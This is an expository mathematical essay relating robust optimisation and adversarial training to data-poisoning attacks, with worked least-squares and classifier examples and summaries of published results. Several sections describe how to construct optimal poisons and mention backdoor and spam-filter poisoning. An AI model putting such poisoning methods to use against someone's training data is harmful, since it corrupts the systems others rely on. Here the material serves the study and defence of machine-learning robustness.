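# Robust optimisation, adversarial training and data poisoning: when they are the same problem and when they are not

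## Background: attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that judges a decision by its worst outcome over a set of allowed changes to the data. Adversarial training applies it to machine learning by repeatedly replacing the training inputs with their worst allowed versions, so that the finished model copes with hostile inputs. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds training examples before training starts so that the resulting model makes mistakes. Researchers developed the defence and the attack largely in separate literatures, but the two can look almost identical when written mathematically. In both, a learner seeks a low loss and an adversary seeks a high one. If the two problems have the same allowed changes and the same loss, they differ only in whether the learner or the adversary moves first, and sometimes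 that doesn't affect the result.

A model is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x (an image, an email, a row of measurements) into a prediction. The numbers θ are its adjustable parameters. A loss measures how far the prediction is from the correct label y. Training means searching for the θ with the smallest total loss on a set of examples, in the hope that the loss will also be small on new examples from the same source. The clean risk is the expected loss on untampered examples from that source.

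An adversary can attack a model during training or after it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the familiar example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that looks the same to a human. The second photograph is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data and need not alter the test inputs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explicitly assumes this in its study of support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

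Poisoning is practical because so much training data comes from strangers. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), an attacker can leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, or send samples to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model, each participant controls its own share of the data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

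### Three problems

Let X₀ be the matrix whose rows are the n clean training inputs, with the labels held fixed. Let U be the set of matrices the attacker may change X₀ into, L(θ, X) the total loss of model θ on the data X, and C(θ) the clean risk of θ.

| Problem | Written out | Order of play |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | min over θ of [ max over X in U of L(θ, X) ] | Learner first, attacker second |
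| Poisoning of the training loss | max over X in U of [ min over θ of L(θ, X) ] | Attacker first, learner second |
| General poisoning | max over X in U of C(θ̂(X)), where θ̂(X) is the θ that minimises L(θ, X) | Attacker first, learner second, scored on clean data |

The robust value is the optimal value of the robust training problem, and the poisoning value is the optimal value of the training-loss problem. In *Data Poisoning for Linear Models*, an undated preprint, Narang, Sinha and colleagues observe that swapping the min and the max turns one problem into the other. Their attacker aims to make the training set so hard to fit that the learner learns nothing.

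Most poisoners have a different goal, which general poisoning describes better. Tao and colleagues break the attack into steps. The attacker starts with a clean sample, shifts some of the inputs by at most ε and leaves the labels unchanged. The learner then trains on the result and is judged by its risk on clean data. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation (training) sits inside another (the attack) as a constraint. It is hard because, to judge any candidate poison, the attacker must work out which model the learner would end up with. The attacker can solve the inner problem exactly for simple classifiers, but for neural networks, as Goldblum and colleagues explain, attackers use approximations, such as simulating several steps of training and differentiating through them.

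A toy example shows how the three problems differ. Suppose the training set is the single number 0, the attacker may move it by at most 1, and the model is a guess m with loss |m − x|.

- If the learner moves first, the best guess is m = 0. The attacker then moves the point to 1 or −1, and the robust value is 1.
- If the attacker moves first, the learner simply guesses wherever the point has gone. The loss is 0, and so is the poisoning value.
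- In the general problem the attacker moves the point to 1 and the learner guesses 1, with a perfect training loss. On the clean point, 0, that guess costs 1.

A poisoner can therefore do full damage while the training loss stays very low. Narang and colleagues likewise argue that an attack on test performance need not reduce training performance at all.

### Why moving second helps

The poisoning value never exceeds the robust value. To see this, take any model θ′ and any allowed data X′. Then

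min over θ of L(θ, X′) ≤ L(θ′, X′) ≤ max over X in U of L(θ′, X).

The left side does not depend on θ′ and the right side does not depend on X′, so the inequality still holds when we choose X′ to maximise the left side and θ′ to minimise the right side. The left side then equals the poisoning value, and the right side equals the robust value.

This is weak duality, and the robust value minus the poisoning value is the duality gap. The second player can tailor a reply to the first player's choice, whereas the first player has to commit to something that stands up to every reply. A learner who trains on poisoned data moves second and can fit the data supplied, an advantage that is lost if the learner publishes a model before the attack. In the toy case, this advantage eliminates the entire loss. The gap is zero in other cases, roughly when L is convex in θ and concave in whatever the attacker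 chooses.

Weak duality does not cover general poisoning. The proof requires the learner to minimise the same quantity that the attacker maximises, but in general poisoning the learner minimises the loss on poisoned data while the attacker maximises the loss on clean data.

### The ∞-Wasserstein ball

The matrix notation records where each row moved. Much of the theory omits this information and treats the data as a probability distribution, which requires a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

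The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the length of the longest move needed to turn one into the other, when points are matched to make that longest move as short as possible. For example, suppose a clean distribution puts a third of its probability on each of the points 0, 1 and 5, and after an attack the points are at 1, 2 and 5. The new distribution doesn't show which point moved where. The longest move was 1 if 0 moved to 1 and 1 moved to 2, but it was 2 if 0 moved to 2 and 1 stayed in place. No matching has a longest move shorter than 1, so the distance is 1. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the clean distribution contains every distribution within distance ε of it, which means every distribution an attacker can produce by moving each point at most ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives the general definition, which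 considers all ways of transporting the probability from one distribution to the other and ignores moves of probability zero.

The more common 1-Wasserstein distance averages the moves instead. If only the third point moves, from 5 to 6.5, the average move is 0.5 and the longest is 1.5, so with ε = 1 the new distribution lies inside the 1-Wasserstein ball but outside the ∞-Wasserstein ball. Kuhn and colleagues note that the ∞-Wasserstein distance depends only on the largest distance moved, regardless of how much probability moves that far. Under this distance, an attacker therefore cannot move one point further than ε by leaving the other two alone.

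An attacker working with distributions gains one freedom, which is to split the probability at a single point. In the toy case, the attacker can send half of the probability at 0 to −1 and half to +1. Every guess between −1 and +1 then has an expected loss of 1, so the poisoning value rises from 0 to 1 and the duality gap disappears. The result is a least favourable distribution, meaning an allowed distribution on which the best model's loss is highest. An attacker cannot make this split in a real data set with one copy of each example, but can come close in a large one with many near-identical examples.

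For classification, Tao and colleagues treat changing a label as moving an infinite distance, so every distribution in the ball keeps its labels. The worst clean risk over the ball then equals the expected loss when each input is replaced by its own worst version within ε, which is the quantity adversarial training minimises. The distributional view assumes that the learner shuffles the examples. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that if the learner processes them in a fixed order, an attacker might exploit the order too, which the ball does not account for.

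### What the attacker may change, and to what end

A perturbation budget of 0.5 allows different attacks depending on whether it limits each example or the whole data matrix. A per-example budget lets every input move by up to ε, as the ∞-Wasserstein ball does, so the attacker can find the worst case by solving a separate small problem for each example. A whole-matrix budget limits the size of the entire perturbation at once. Narang and colleagues measure that size by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If 100 examples each move by 0.5 in the same direction, the per-example size is 0.5, but the spectral norm is 0.5 × √100 = 5. A spectral budget of 0.5 therefore rules out this attack, although it still lets any single example move by 0.5 if the others stay fixed.

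The other option is to limit the number of examples the attacker may alter or add to k. This does not limit distance, so adding one point far from all the others is allowed under a budget of k = 1 but exceeds any small ∞-Wasserstein budget. Statisticians who study contaminated samples usually count examples, and they also ask whether the adversary acts before or after seeing the sample. Which budget is realistic depends on the attacker's access to the data. Perturbing every example slightly requires control of the original data set, as Narang and colleagues point out. A stranger on the internet can more plausibly add a few items to someone else's data set.

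Poisoners also have different goals, and changing the goal means replacing C in the general problem with another score. An availability poison lowers accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and it is called a delusive attack when all the labels stay correct. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early example against the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker filled messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate email, so that the filter began to score legitimate email as spam. A targeted poison changes the prediction on one chosen input and ideally no others. Their example is Venomave, which makes a speech recogniser mishear one particular person saying one particular digit.

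In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. The attacker later adds the trigger to an input to produce that behaviour. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers' goals by whether they target a system's availability, integrity or privacy.

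Only the availability goal closely resembles an attack on the training loss. An attacker planting a backdoor would prefer the model to work well on all other inputs, because a visibly broken model is more likely to be inspected. There is little reason to expect a min-max problem over the total loss to describe that attacker.

### Early history

The worst-case idea is much older than deep learning. Abraham Wald's maximin model, from the middle of the twentieth century, ranks decisions by their worst outcome. Kuhn and colleagues credit Soyster with bringing robust optimisation into mathematical programming in 1973, after which the field neglected it until the late 1990s. As part of that revival, *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) fitted a linear model to data known only up to a bounded error, with no adversary assumed, and minimised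 the worst-case residual. This took about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. The method can also be interpreted as Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large coefficients.

The idea of a malicious attacker came from computer security. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) copied a training image of a handwritten digit, flipped its label and then repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the loss on separate validation data, recomputing the classifier after each adjustment. This is the bilevel problem with a budget of one added example. In the runs shown, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The training sets held only 100 images, so the added image was about 1 per cent of the data.

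A year later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it, so the search determined the size of the perturbation, with no limit set beforehand. Many of their examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. Mixing adversarial examples into the training data modestly improved results on handwritten digits, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) described the procedure as impractical at the time because each example required a separate, computationally intensive optimisation.

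Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote adversarial training as the min-max problem in the table and traced the formulation back to Wald. Their inner loop takes several gradient steps to raise the loss on an input, moving the input back into the allowed set after each step. The outer loop then updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Neither loop is proven to find the true optimum. In their experiments, 100,000 random restarts of the inner loop around a single image ended at very similar losses, which suggests but does not prove that gradient-based attacks could not raise the loss much further.

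## Least-squares regression with perturbed inputs

Linear regression makes the two orders of play easy to compare, because the learner's problem has an exact solution and, under some budgets, so does the attacker's. The rows of X₀ are again the n clean inputs, and its columns are the features. The fixed labels form a vector y. A model is a vector w with one weight per feature, and its predictions are X₀w. The Euclidean length of a vector v is ‖v‖, and the residual of the model w on the data X is ‖Xw − y‖. Least squares picks the w with the smallest residual. This w also minimises the squared residual, which is the sum of squared errors, so either can serve as the training loss.

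Narang and colleagues formulate the robust and poisoning problems for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to least squares to discourage large weights. They describe the two problems as duals, but this establishes only weak duality. The squared residual is convex rather than concave in the attacker's choice, so the usual condition for a zero duality gap fails, and each kind of budget needs its own calculation.

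Weak duality is still useful, because the robust value caps the damage any poisoner can do to the training loss. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study an application where the attacker wants to raise the training error itself. A learned index is a database structure that uses regression to predict where a key sits in a sorted list and then searches around that position, so a worse fit means a slower search. The attacker inserts a limited number of keys, and each insertion also shifts the position of every larger key by one. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the most damaging single insertion is 12. A greedy attacker then adds 10, but inserting 37 and 38 instead does more harm. Sato and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error any attack can cause, partly by swapping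 the min and the max. Across 3,000 test cases, the bound was at most 1.092 times the error caused by the optimal attack.

### A convex approximation and an experiment

For given data X, the smallest possible ridge loss is

yᵀy − yᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The first term is the loss of a model that always predicts zero, and the second is the reduction in loss from using the features. The attacker wants an allowed X that makes this reduction small. The product XᵀX inside the inverse makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

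Narang and colleagues replace XᵀX + λI with a new matrix U and require only that U − XᵀX − λI have no negative eigenvalues, a weaker condition than equality. This turns the problem into a semidefinite programme, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Every choice allowed in the original problem is still allowed in the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem's optimal value is an upper bound on the poisoning value.

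On its own, that bound is useless because U can grow without limit, which drives the improvement term to zero and the bound up to yᵀy. Narang and colleagues recognise this problem and try two remedies. The first penalises the trace of U (the sum of its diagonal entries), which keeps U small, but the penalised optimum is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The second calculates the largest and smallest values each entry of U could take under the perturbation budget and adds those limits as constraints, which preserves the guarantee.

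They tested the method on synthetic data with 100 examples and 10 features, where the labels were a linear function of the features plus a little noise. For each budget they solved the relaxation and fitted a least-squares model to the poisoned data it produced. The loss of that fit is a lower bound on the poisoning value, since it comes from an attack the budget allows, and the robust value is an upper bound. The mean length of a row was 3.06, and perturbing each row by about 0.5 raised the lowest achievable training loss from under 10 to almost 100. As the budget grew, the loss followed a similar trend to the robust value, and did so more closely with the trace penalty. This suggests that an attacker who moved first could do about as much damage as one who waited to see the model.

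A perturbation of 0.5 may be larger than it sounds. Narang and colleagues mostly limit the largest entry of each row's perturbation. If they measured the 0.5 that way, a row with ten features could move a distance of up to 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6, about half its typical length.

They also checked each model on the clean data. The robust model was close to optimal there for budgets up to about 0.8, while the model fitted to poisoned data did badly even for small budgets. It did well again at a budget of around 1.0, and they don't explain why. They point out that swapping the min and the max in a convex problem usually gives similar solutions, but did not here.

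### The exact attack under a spectral-norm budget

When the budget ε limits the spectral norm of the whole perturbation, Narang and colleagues solve the attacker's problem exactly for least squares with no ridge penalty. For given X, the smallest residual is the length of the part of y that no combination of the columns of X can reproduce. If that part is not zero, its length equals the largest value of uᵀy among unit vectors u perpendicular to every column of X. The attacker can therefore choose u first and then check whether some allowed X has every column perpendicular to u. Narang and colleagues prove that such an X exists exactly when ‖X₀ᵀu‖ ≤ ε.

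This removes X from the problem, so the attacker only has to find the unit vector u that maximises uᵀy subject to this one condition. If y scaled to length 1 meets the condition, it is the best u. Otherwise the attacker searches over a single number r. Let σᵢ be the singular values of X₀, which measure how strongly the columns of X₀ point in each of n perpendicular directions, and let dᵢ be the component of y in the i-th direction. The best u has components proportional to dᵢ / (1 + rσᵢ²), where r is just large enough to satisfy the budget. (The printed algorithm multiplies by 1 + rσᵢ², but its derivation gives division.) So u is a version of y damped most in the directions where the features are strongest. The attacker then subtracts from each column of X₀ its component along u, which gives X = (I − uuᵀ)X₀.

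Narang and colleagues conclude that the best attack lowers the rank of the data, meaning the number of linearly independent columns. Their evidence is a plot of a regression with one feature, in which the inputs all move towards zero as the budget grows. The exact solution supports a weaker claim, that the attack confines the columns to the space perpendicular to u, which has n − 1 dimensions. If X₀ has n independent columns, the attack must lower its rank. With 100 examples and 10 features, the attack tilts the ten columns away from y, but they normally stay independent, so the rank is still 10.

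### When the two values are equal

The robust and poisoning values are equal under this budget if there are more examples than the rank of X₀. Narang and colleagues do not claim this equality, but it follows from their construction in a few steps.

In the robust problem, a perturbation Δ of spectral norm at most ε changes the predictions of a fixed w by Δw, whose length is at most ε‖w‖. The attacker can reach this bound with a change in the same direction as the existing errors, so the worst residual has length ‖X₀w − y‖ + ε‖w‖. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) reduced the robust problem to minimising this expression, and El Ghaoui and Lebret independently solved a similar problem at about the same time.

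The length of any vector v is the largest value of uᵀv over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The robust value is therefore

min over w of [ max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of ( uᵀ(y − X₀w) + ε‖w‖ ) ].

This expression is convex in w and linear in u, so swapping the min and the max is now legitimate. For a given u, the terms containing w are ε‖w‖ − (X₀ᵀu)ᵀw. If ‖X₀ᵀu‖ ≤ ε, their minimum is 0, at w = 0. If not, they fall without limit as w grows in the direction of X₀ᵀu. Only the first kind of u can attain the maximum, which gives

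robust value = max of uᵀy over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and ‖X₀ᵀu‖ ≤ ε.

Now let the attacker move first. Take any u of length exactly 1 with ‖X₀ᵀu‖ ≤ ε, and poison the data with X = (I − uuᵀ)X₀. The perturbation is −u(X₀ᵀu)ᵀ. Its spectral norm is ‖X₀ᵀu‖, so the budget allows it. Every column of X is perpendicular to u, so whichever w the learner picks,

‖y − Xw‖ ≥ uᵀ(y − Xw) = uᵀy.

The attacker can therefore guarantee the largest uᵀy that a unit vector u can achieve. The robust value differs only in that its formula also allows vectors shorter than 1. If there are more examples than the rank of X₀, some unit vector z is perpendicular to every column of X₀. Adding a multiple of z to a short u doesn't change X₀ᵀu, and with the right sign it doesn't lower uᵀy, so the attacker can lengthen u to exactly 1. The poisoning value is then at least the robust value, and by weak duality it is also at most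 the robust value, so the two are equal.

When the robust and poisoning values are equal, the robust model is also a best fit to the optimally poisoned data. This is because its residual on that data is at most the robust value, and no model has a residual there below the poisoning value. If the best fit is unique, the resulting model is the same whether the model or the perturbation is chosen first.

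A single example shows why the condition matters. Suppose the input is 5, the label is 4 and ε = 3. The attacker can move the input anywhere between 2 and 8. If the learner chooses w after the attacker moves, it can always fit the label exactly, so the poisoning value is 0. If the learner chooses first, its best choice is w = 0.8, which gives a worst-case residual of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The robust value is therefore 2.4, and so is the gap between the two values.

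Regression with at least as many features as examples usually falls into this case. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved that with more features than examples and a per-example budget below a threshold, adversarial training picks the smallest weights that fit the clean data perfectly. Its worst-case loss is still positive. A poisoner whose budget is too small to lower the rank cannot raise the training loss, because the learner fits the altered data perfectly too.

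### A worked example with two data points

Adding a second example with input 0 and label 3 gives X₀ = (5, 0) and y = (4, 3), again with ε = 3. There are two examples and the rank is 1, so the values should be equal.

With one feature, X₀ is a single column. X₀ and y are then points in a plane with one axis per example. The attacker may move the column anywhere within a circle of radius 3 around (5, 0). The learner multiplies the column by w, so the predictions can be any point on the line through the origin and the column. The smallest residual is the distance from y to that line.

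On the clean data, the line is the horizontal axis. The best fit is w = 0.8, which predicts (4, 0) and has a residual of 3.

A learner who moves first minimises √((5w − 4)² + 9) + 3w. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.35, where the residual on the clean data is 3.75 and the attacker can add 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, so the worst case is 4.8. The clean fit has a worst case of 3 + 2.4 = 5.4.

An attacker who moves first wants to tilt the line as far from y as possible. The furthest tilt that the circle permits is the tangent from the origin, which touches the circle at (3.2, −2.4). That point is the optimal poison. In the notation of the derivation, u = (0.6, 0.8), ‖X₀ᵀu‖ is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and uᵀy is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Least squares on the poisoned inputs gives

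w = (3.2 × 4 − 2.4 × 3) / (3.2² + 2.4²) = 5.6 / 16 = 0.35,

with a residual of 4.8. The model and the value are the same as before. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw this same tangent to locate the robust solution, without any poisoner in mind.

The attack raises the training residual from 3 to 4.8, but the poisoned model's residual on the clean data is only 3.75. An attacker who wanted to increase the clean residual would do better to move the column to (2, 0). The learner would then choose w = 2, which leaves the training residual at 3 but raises the clean residual to about 6.7.

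This casts some doubt on the clean-data results in the experiment by Narang and colleagues. If an optimal poison leads the learner to the robust model, and the robust model does well on clean data, then the poisoned model should do well too. But they used a per-example budget, for which the equality need not hold, and their poisons came from a relaxation that only loosely determines X. Those two features may have contributed as much to the damage they saw on clean data as the attacker's attempt to raise the training loss.

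### A gap under a per-example budget

Consider two identical examples, each with input 1 and label 1, and let the attacker move each input by up to 0.5. The training loss is the sum of squared errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula for the robust problem under such a budget. The attacker can increase the size of each error by ε times a norm of w, which is ε|w| with one feature. For w between 0 and 1, the worst error on each example is (1 − w) + 0.5w = 1 − 0.5w. This falls to its minimum of 0.5 at w = 1 and rises for larger w, so the robust value is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

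If the attacker moves first and shifts both inputs to the same place, the learner can fit them perfectly. The attacker does best by moving them as far apart as possible, to 0.5 and 1.5. The learner's best reply is w = 0.8, which leaves errors of 0.6 and 0.2 and a loss of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. The two orders of play therefore give different models, and their losses differ by 0.1.

A whole-matrix budget closes this gap. Two moves of 0.5 in the same direction have a spectral norm of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. An attacker who can use that budget in any way can move the inputs to about 0.32 and 1.18, and the learner's best fit is then w = 1 with a loss of 0.5. This moves the first input by 0.68 and the second by 0.18, so a limit of 0.5 on each example would rule it out.

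Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place the robust versions of the two budgets at opposite ends of one family. In their formulation, the attacker gives example i an allowance tᵢ, and the budget limits the size of the whole list of allowances in a p-norm. With p = 2, the mean of the squared allowances can be at most δ², so the attacker can pool them. The worst-case loss is then the square of

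√(mean squared error) + δ × (a norm of w).

As p grows, the attacker is less able to concentrate the allowances, and at p = ∞ each tᵢ is at most δ, which is ordinary adversarial training. The range of p starts at 2 because the worst-case squared error is infinite for smaller values. The attacker can then move a tiny share of the probability extremely far, and the squared loss grows faster with distance than the amount the move counts towards the attacker's limit.

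In the two-example problem, the robust value is 0.5 at both ends of this family, with w = 1 each time. Only the poisoning value changes, from 0.5 with a pooled budget to 0.4 with a separate limit on each example. The gap between the robust and poisoning values under the per-example budget is partly due to having so few examples. With four identical examples, an attacker could make the two values equal by moving three inputs to 0.5 and one to 1.5.

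### Robustness as regularisation

In the example with X₀ = (5, 0), poisoning reduced the weight from 0.8 to 0.35. Statisticians usually use regularisation to shrink weights on purpose and stop a model from fitting noise. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) work out when a robust regression problem is exactly the same as a regularised one.

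Their central result generalises the step that turned the worst case into ‖X₀w − y‖ + ε‖w‖. They measure the errors with one norm and the weights with another, and allow every perturbation that turns weights of size s into prediction changes of size at most εs. The worst-case loss is then exactly the clean loss plus ε times the size of the weights. The worst perturbation has rank one, moving all the rows along a single direction, each in proportion to its current error.

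The penalty depends on the budget. In the cases below, eᵢ is the error on clean example i, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| What ε limits | Training loss | What robust training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the whole perturbation | Residual | ‖X₀w − y‖ + ε‖w‖ |
| Length of the change to each column | Residual | ‖X₀w − y‖ + ε‖w‖₁ |
| Length of the change to each row | Sum of absolute errors | Σ\|eᵢ\| + nε‖w‖ |
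| Length of the change to each row | Sum of squared errors | Σ(\|eᵢ\| + ε‖w‖)², which does not split into a loss and a penalty |

The first case also holds if ε limits the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The optimal poison has rank one, and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices, so the robust and poisoning values are still equal. The second case is the square-root Lasso, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

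The first case explains the shrunken weight. Under a whole-matrix budget, the robust model minimises the residual plus ε‖w‖ on the clean data, and it is also a best fit to the optimally poisoned data. Ordinary least squares on the poisoned data therefore gives the same weights as adding the penalty to the clean problem.

Ridge regression differs from the penalised problem in squaring both terms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the penalised problem's solution still has the same form as a ridge solution, unless it is zero or fits the data exactly. The matching ridge penalty is ε times the residual divided by ‖w‖. In the example this is 3 × 3.75 / 0.35 ≈ 32, and ridge regression on the clean data with that penalty gives w = 20 / (25 + 32) ≈ 0.35.

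They also find that the weights reach zero once ε is at least ‖X₀ᵀy‖ / ‖y‖, which is 4 in the example. This is the smallest budget that lets a poisoner make the inputs perpendicular to the labels. With ε = 4, the poisoner can move the column to (1.8, −2.4), which is still far from zero but no longer helps to predict the labels, so the learner can do no better than predict zero.

The exact equivalence fails for least squares with a budget on each row. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that when the robust and penalised problems are not equivalent, they may have no solution in common at any penalty strength. The practical difference can still be small. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with the Lasso, which penalises ‖w‖₁, on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. Varying the budget in adversarial training and the penalty in the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable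 sets of weights.

The poisoned model can be harder to predict under a per-row budget. In the problem with two identical examples, robust training left the weight at its clean value of 1, while poisoning shrank it to 0.8.

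## Classifiers trained on the worst nearby distribution

In the regression problem with two identical examples, the robust and poisoning values differed partly because the attacker had so few points to place. An attacker who chooses a probability distribution doesn't have this limit, and for many learning problems it then makes no difference whether the attacker or the learner moves first. Adversarial training already amounts to a game against a distribution, even though it attacks each input separately.

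### From worst-case points to a worst-case distribution

The adversarial training loss is the average, over clean inputs, of the largest loss within ε of each input. For a fixed model and fixed labels, it equals the highest expected loss under any distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

- Take any distribution in the ball. Some matching moves each clean input x to a new input x′ at most ε away, so the loss at x′ is at most the largest loss near x. After averaging, the expected loss under the new distribution is at most the adversarial training loss.
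- Now move every clean input to the worst point within reach. The resulting distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss equals the adversarial training loss.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove this equality for general losses. The second argument needs care because an input may have no single worst point, and the worst-case loss can be too irregular to average under the usual definitions. They fix this by assigning probabilities to a larger class of sets, and note that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs elsewhere. Tao and colleagues rely on the same equality in their defence against delusive attacks.

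Pydi and Jog also compare an attacker who must move each input to a single point with one who may choose the point at random. Against a fixed model, the two can do equal damage if the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Randomising helps only an attacker who moves first, as it did in the toy problem with the single number 0.

### When the order of moves stops mattering

Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so if an attacker mixes two distributions equally, the result is the average of their expected losses. Loss is not generally linear in the position of a data point. For example, a regression model with weight 1 has a squared error of 0.25 on an example with label 1 whether the input is 0.5 or 1.5. Placing the input at the midpoint, 1, gives an error of 0, but splitting its probability equally between 0.5 and 1.5 keeps the expected loss at 0.25.

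Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this linearity to prove a minimax theorem. Suppose that the loss on every example is convex in θ and that any weighted average of two allowed models is also allowed. Writing Q for the attacker's distribution, they show that under mild continuity conditions

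min over θ of [ max over Q of the expected loss ] = max over Q of [ min over θ of the expected loss ].

The theorem also needs a form of compactness, which stops the learner from improving for ever by letting its parameters grow. This holds if, for at least one allowed distribution, the models with a loss below any given level form a closed and bounded set. Least squares on a non-zero input satisfies this, since very large weights give very large errors. A separate compactness condition on the attacker's side guarantees that a worst distribution exists. Without it, the attacker may only be able to approach the maximum.

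When the learner and the attacker each have an optimal choice, the two choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own. The attacker's choice is called the least favourable distribution. The robust model is also a best fit to that distribution, as in least squares under a spectral-norm budget.

Shafiee and colleagues mostly limit the average cost of moving probability, which is a looser constraint than limiting how far each point moves. But their framework lets the user choose the cost function. If a move of up to ε costs its own length and any longer move has infinite cost, the average cost is at most ε exactly when no probability moves further than ε. This constraint defines the ∞-Wasserstein ball, and the equality of the two values holds there too.

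### Four copies of one point

Suppose the regression problem has four copies of the example with input 1 and label 1, and the attacker may still move each input by up to 0.5. A learner who moves first chooses w = 1, as with two copies, and the robust value is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0.

An attacker who moves first should set three inputs to 0.5 and one to 1.5. The total squared error of a model w is then

3(1 − 0.5w)² + (1 − 1.5w)² = 1 + 3(w − 1)².

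The best fit is w = 1, with a loss of 1.0. The two values are equal, and both orders of play give the same model.

The proportions follow from how strongly each point pulls on the fit, which in least squares is the error times the input. At w = 1, an input of 0.5 has an error of 0.5 and pulls the weight up with strength 0.25. An input of 1.5 has an error of −0.5 and pulls it down with strength 0.75, so it takes three points at 0.5 to balance one at 1.5. With two copies the attacker cannot balance them, so the learner can reduce its loss by moving away from w = 1.

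| Copies | Moved to 0.5 | Moved to 1.5 | Fitted weight | Poisoning value per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

The robust value per copy is 0.25 in every row. The gap is therefore zero when the number of copies is a multiple of four and very small for any other large number. Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, so the attacker has to rely on similar examples with the same label.

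This optimal poison raises the training loss from 0 to 1.0, but the learner still finds w = 1, which fits the clean data perfectly. An attacker who wanted to damage the model would instead move all four inputs to 0.5. The learner would then choose w = 2, with a training loss of 0 and a loss of 4 on the clean data.

### Classifiers of any shape

Classification error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and it isn't convex in any useful set of parameters. Pydi and Jog instead obtain a minimax theorem by letting the learner use any classifier. With two classes, the learner may assign any region of the input space to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. For each class, the attacker picks a distribution within ε of that class's distribution.

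The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on a given pair of distributions. Pydi and Jog prove that the robust value equals the highest Bayes error the attacker can produce, and that an equilibrium exists. Their minimax theorem assumed that the data had a probability density. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) later removed this assumption.

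*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) works out the attack for two equally common classes with normal distributions of equal variance. The attacker shifts each class by ε towards the other. If the means are −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 2 and ε = 0.5, the best classifier on clean data has its threshold at 0 and an error of 31 per cent. The attack moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the best threshold at 0 but raises the error to 40 per cent. The error is also 40 per cent if this classifier is fixed first and the attacker then perturbs each input, so the order does not change the error here.

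Here too, training on the least favourable data produces a classifier that is optimal on clean data. At ε = 1, however, the attacker can move both means to 0 and make the classes identical, so every classifier has a 50 per cent error on the poisoned data. The two values are still equal, but the threshold at 0 does no better on the poisoned data than its exact reverse, which would have a 69 per cent error on clean data. Frank notes that beyond this point the optimal robust classifier is no longer essentially unique.

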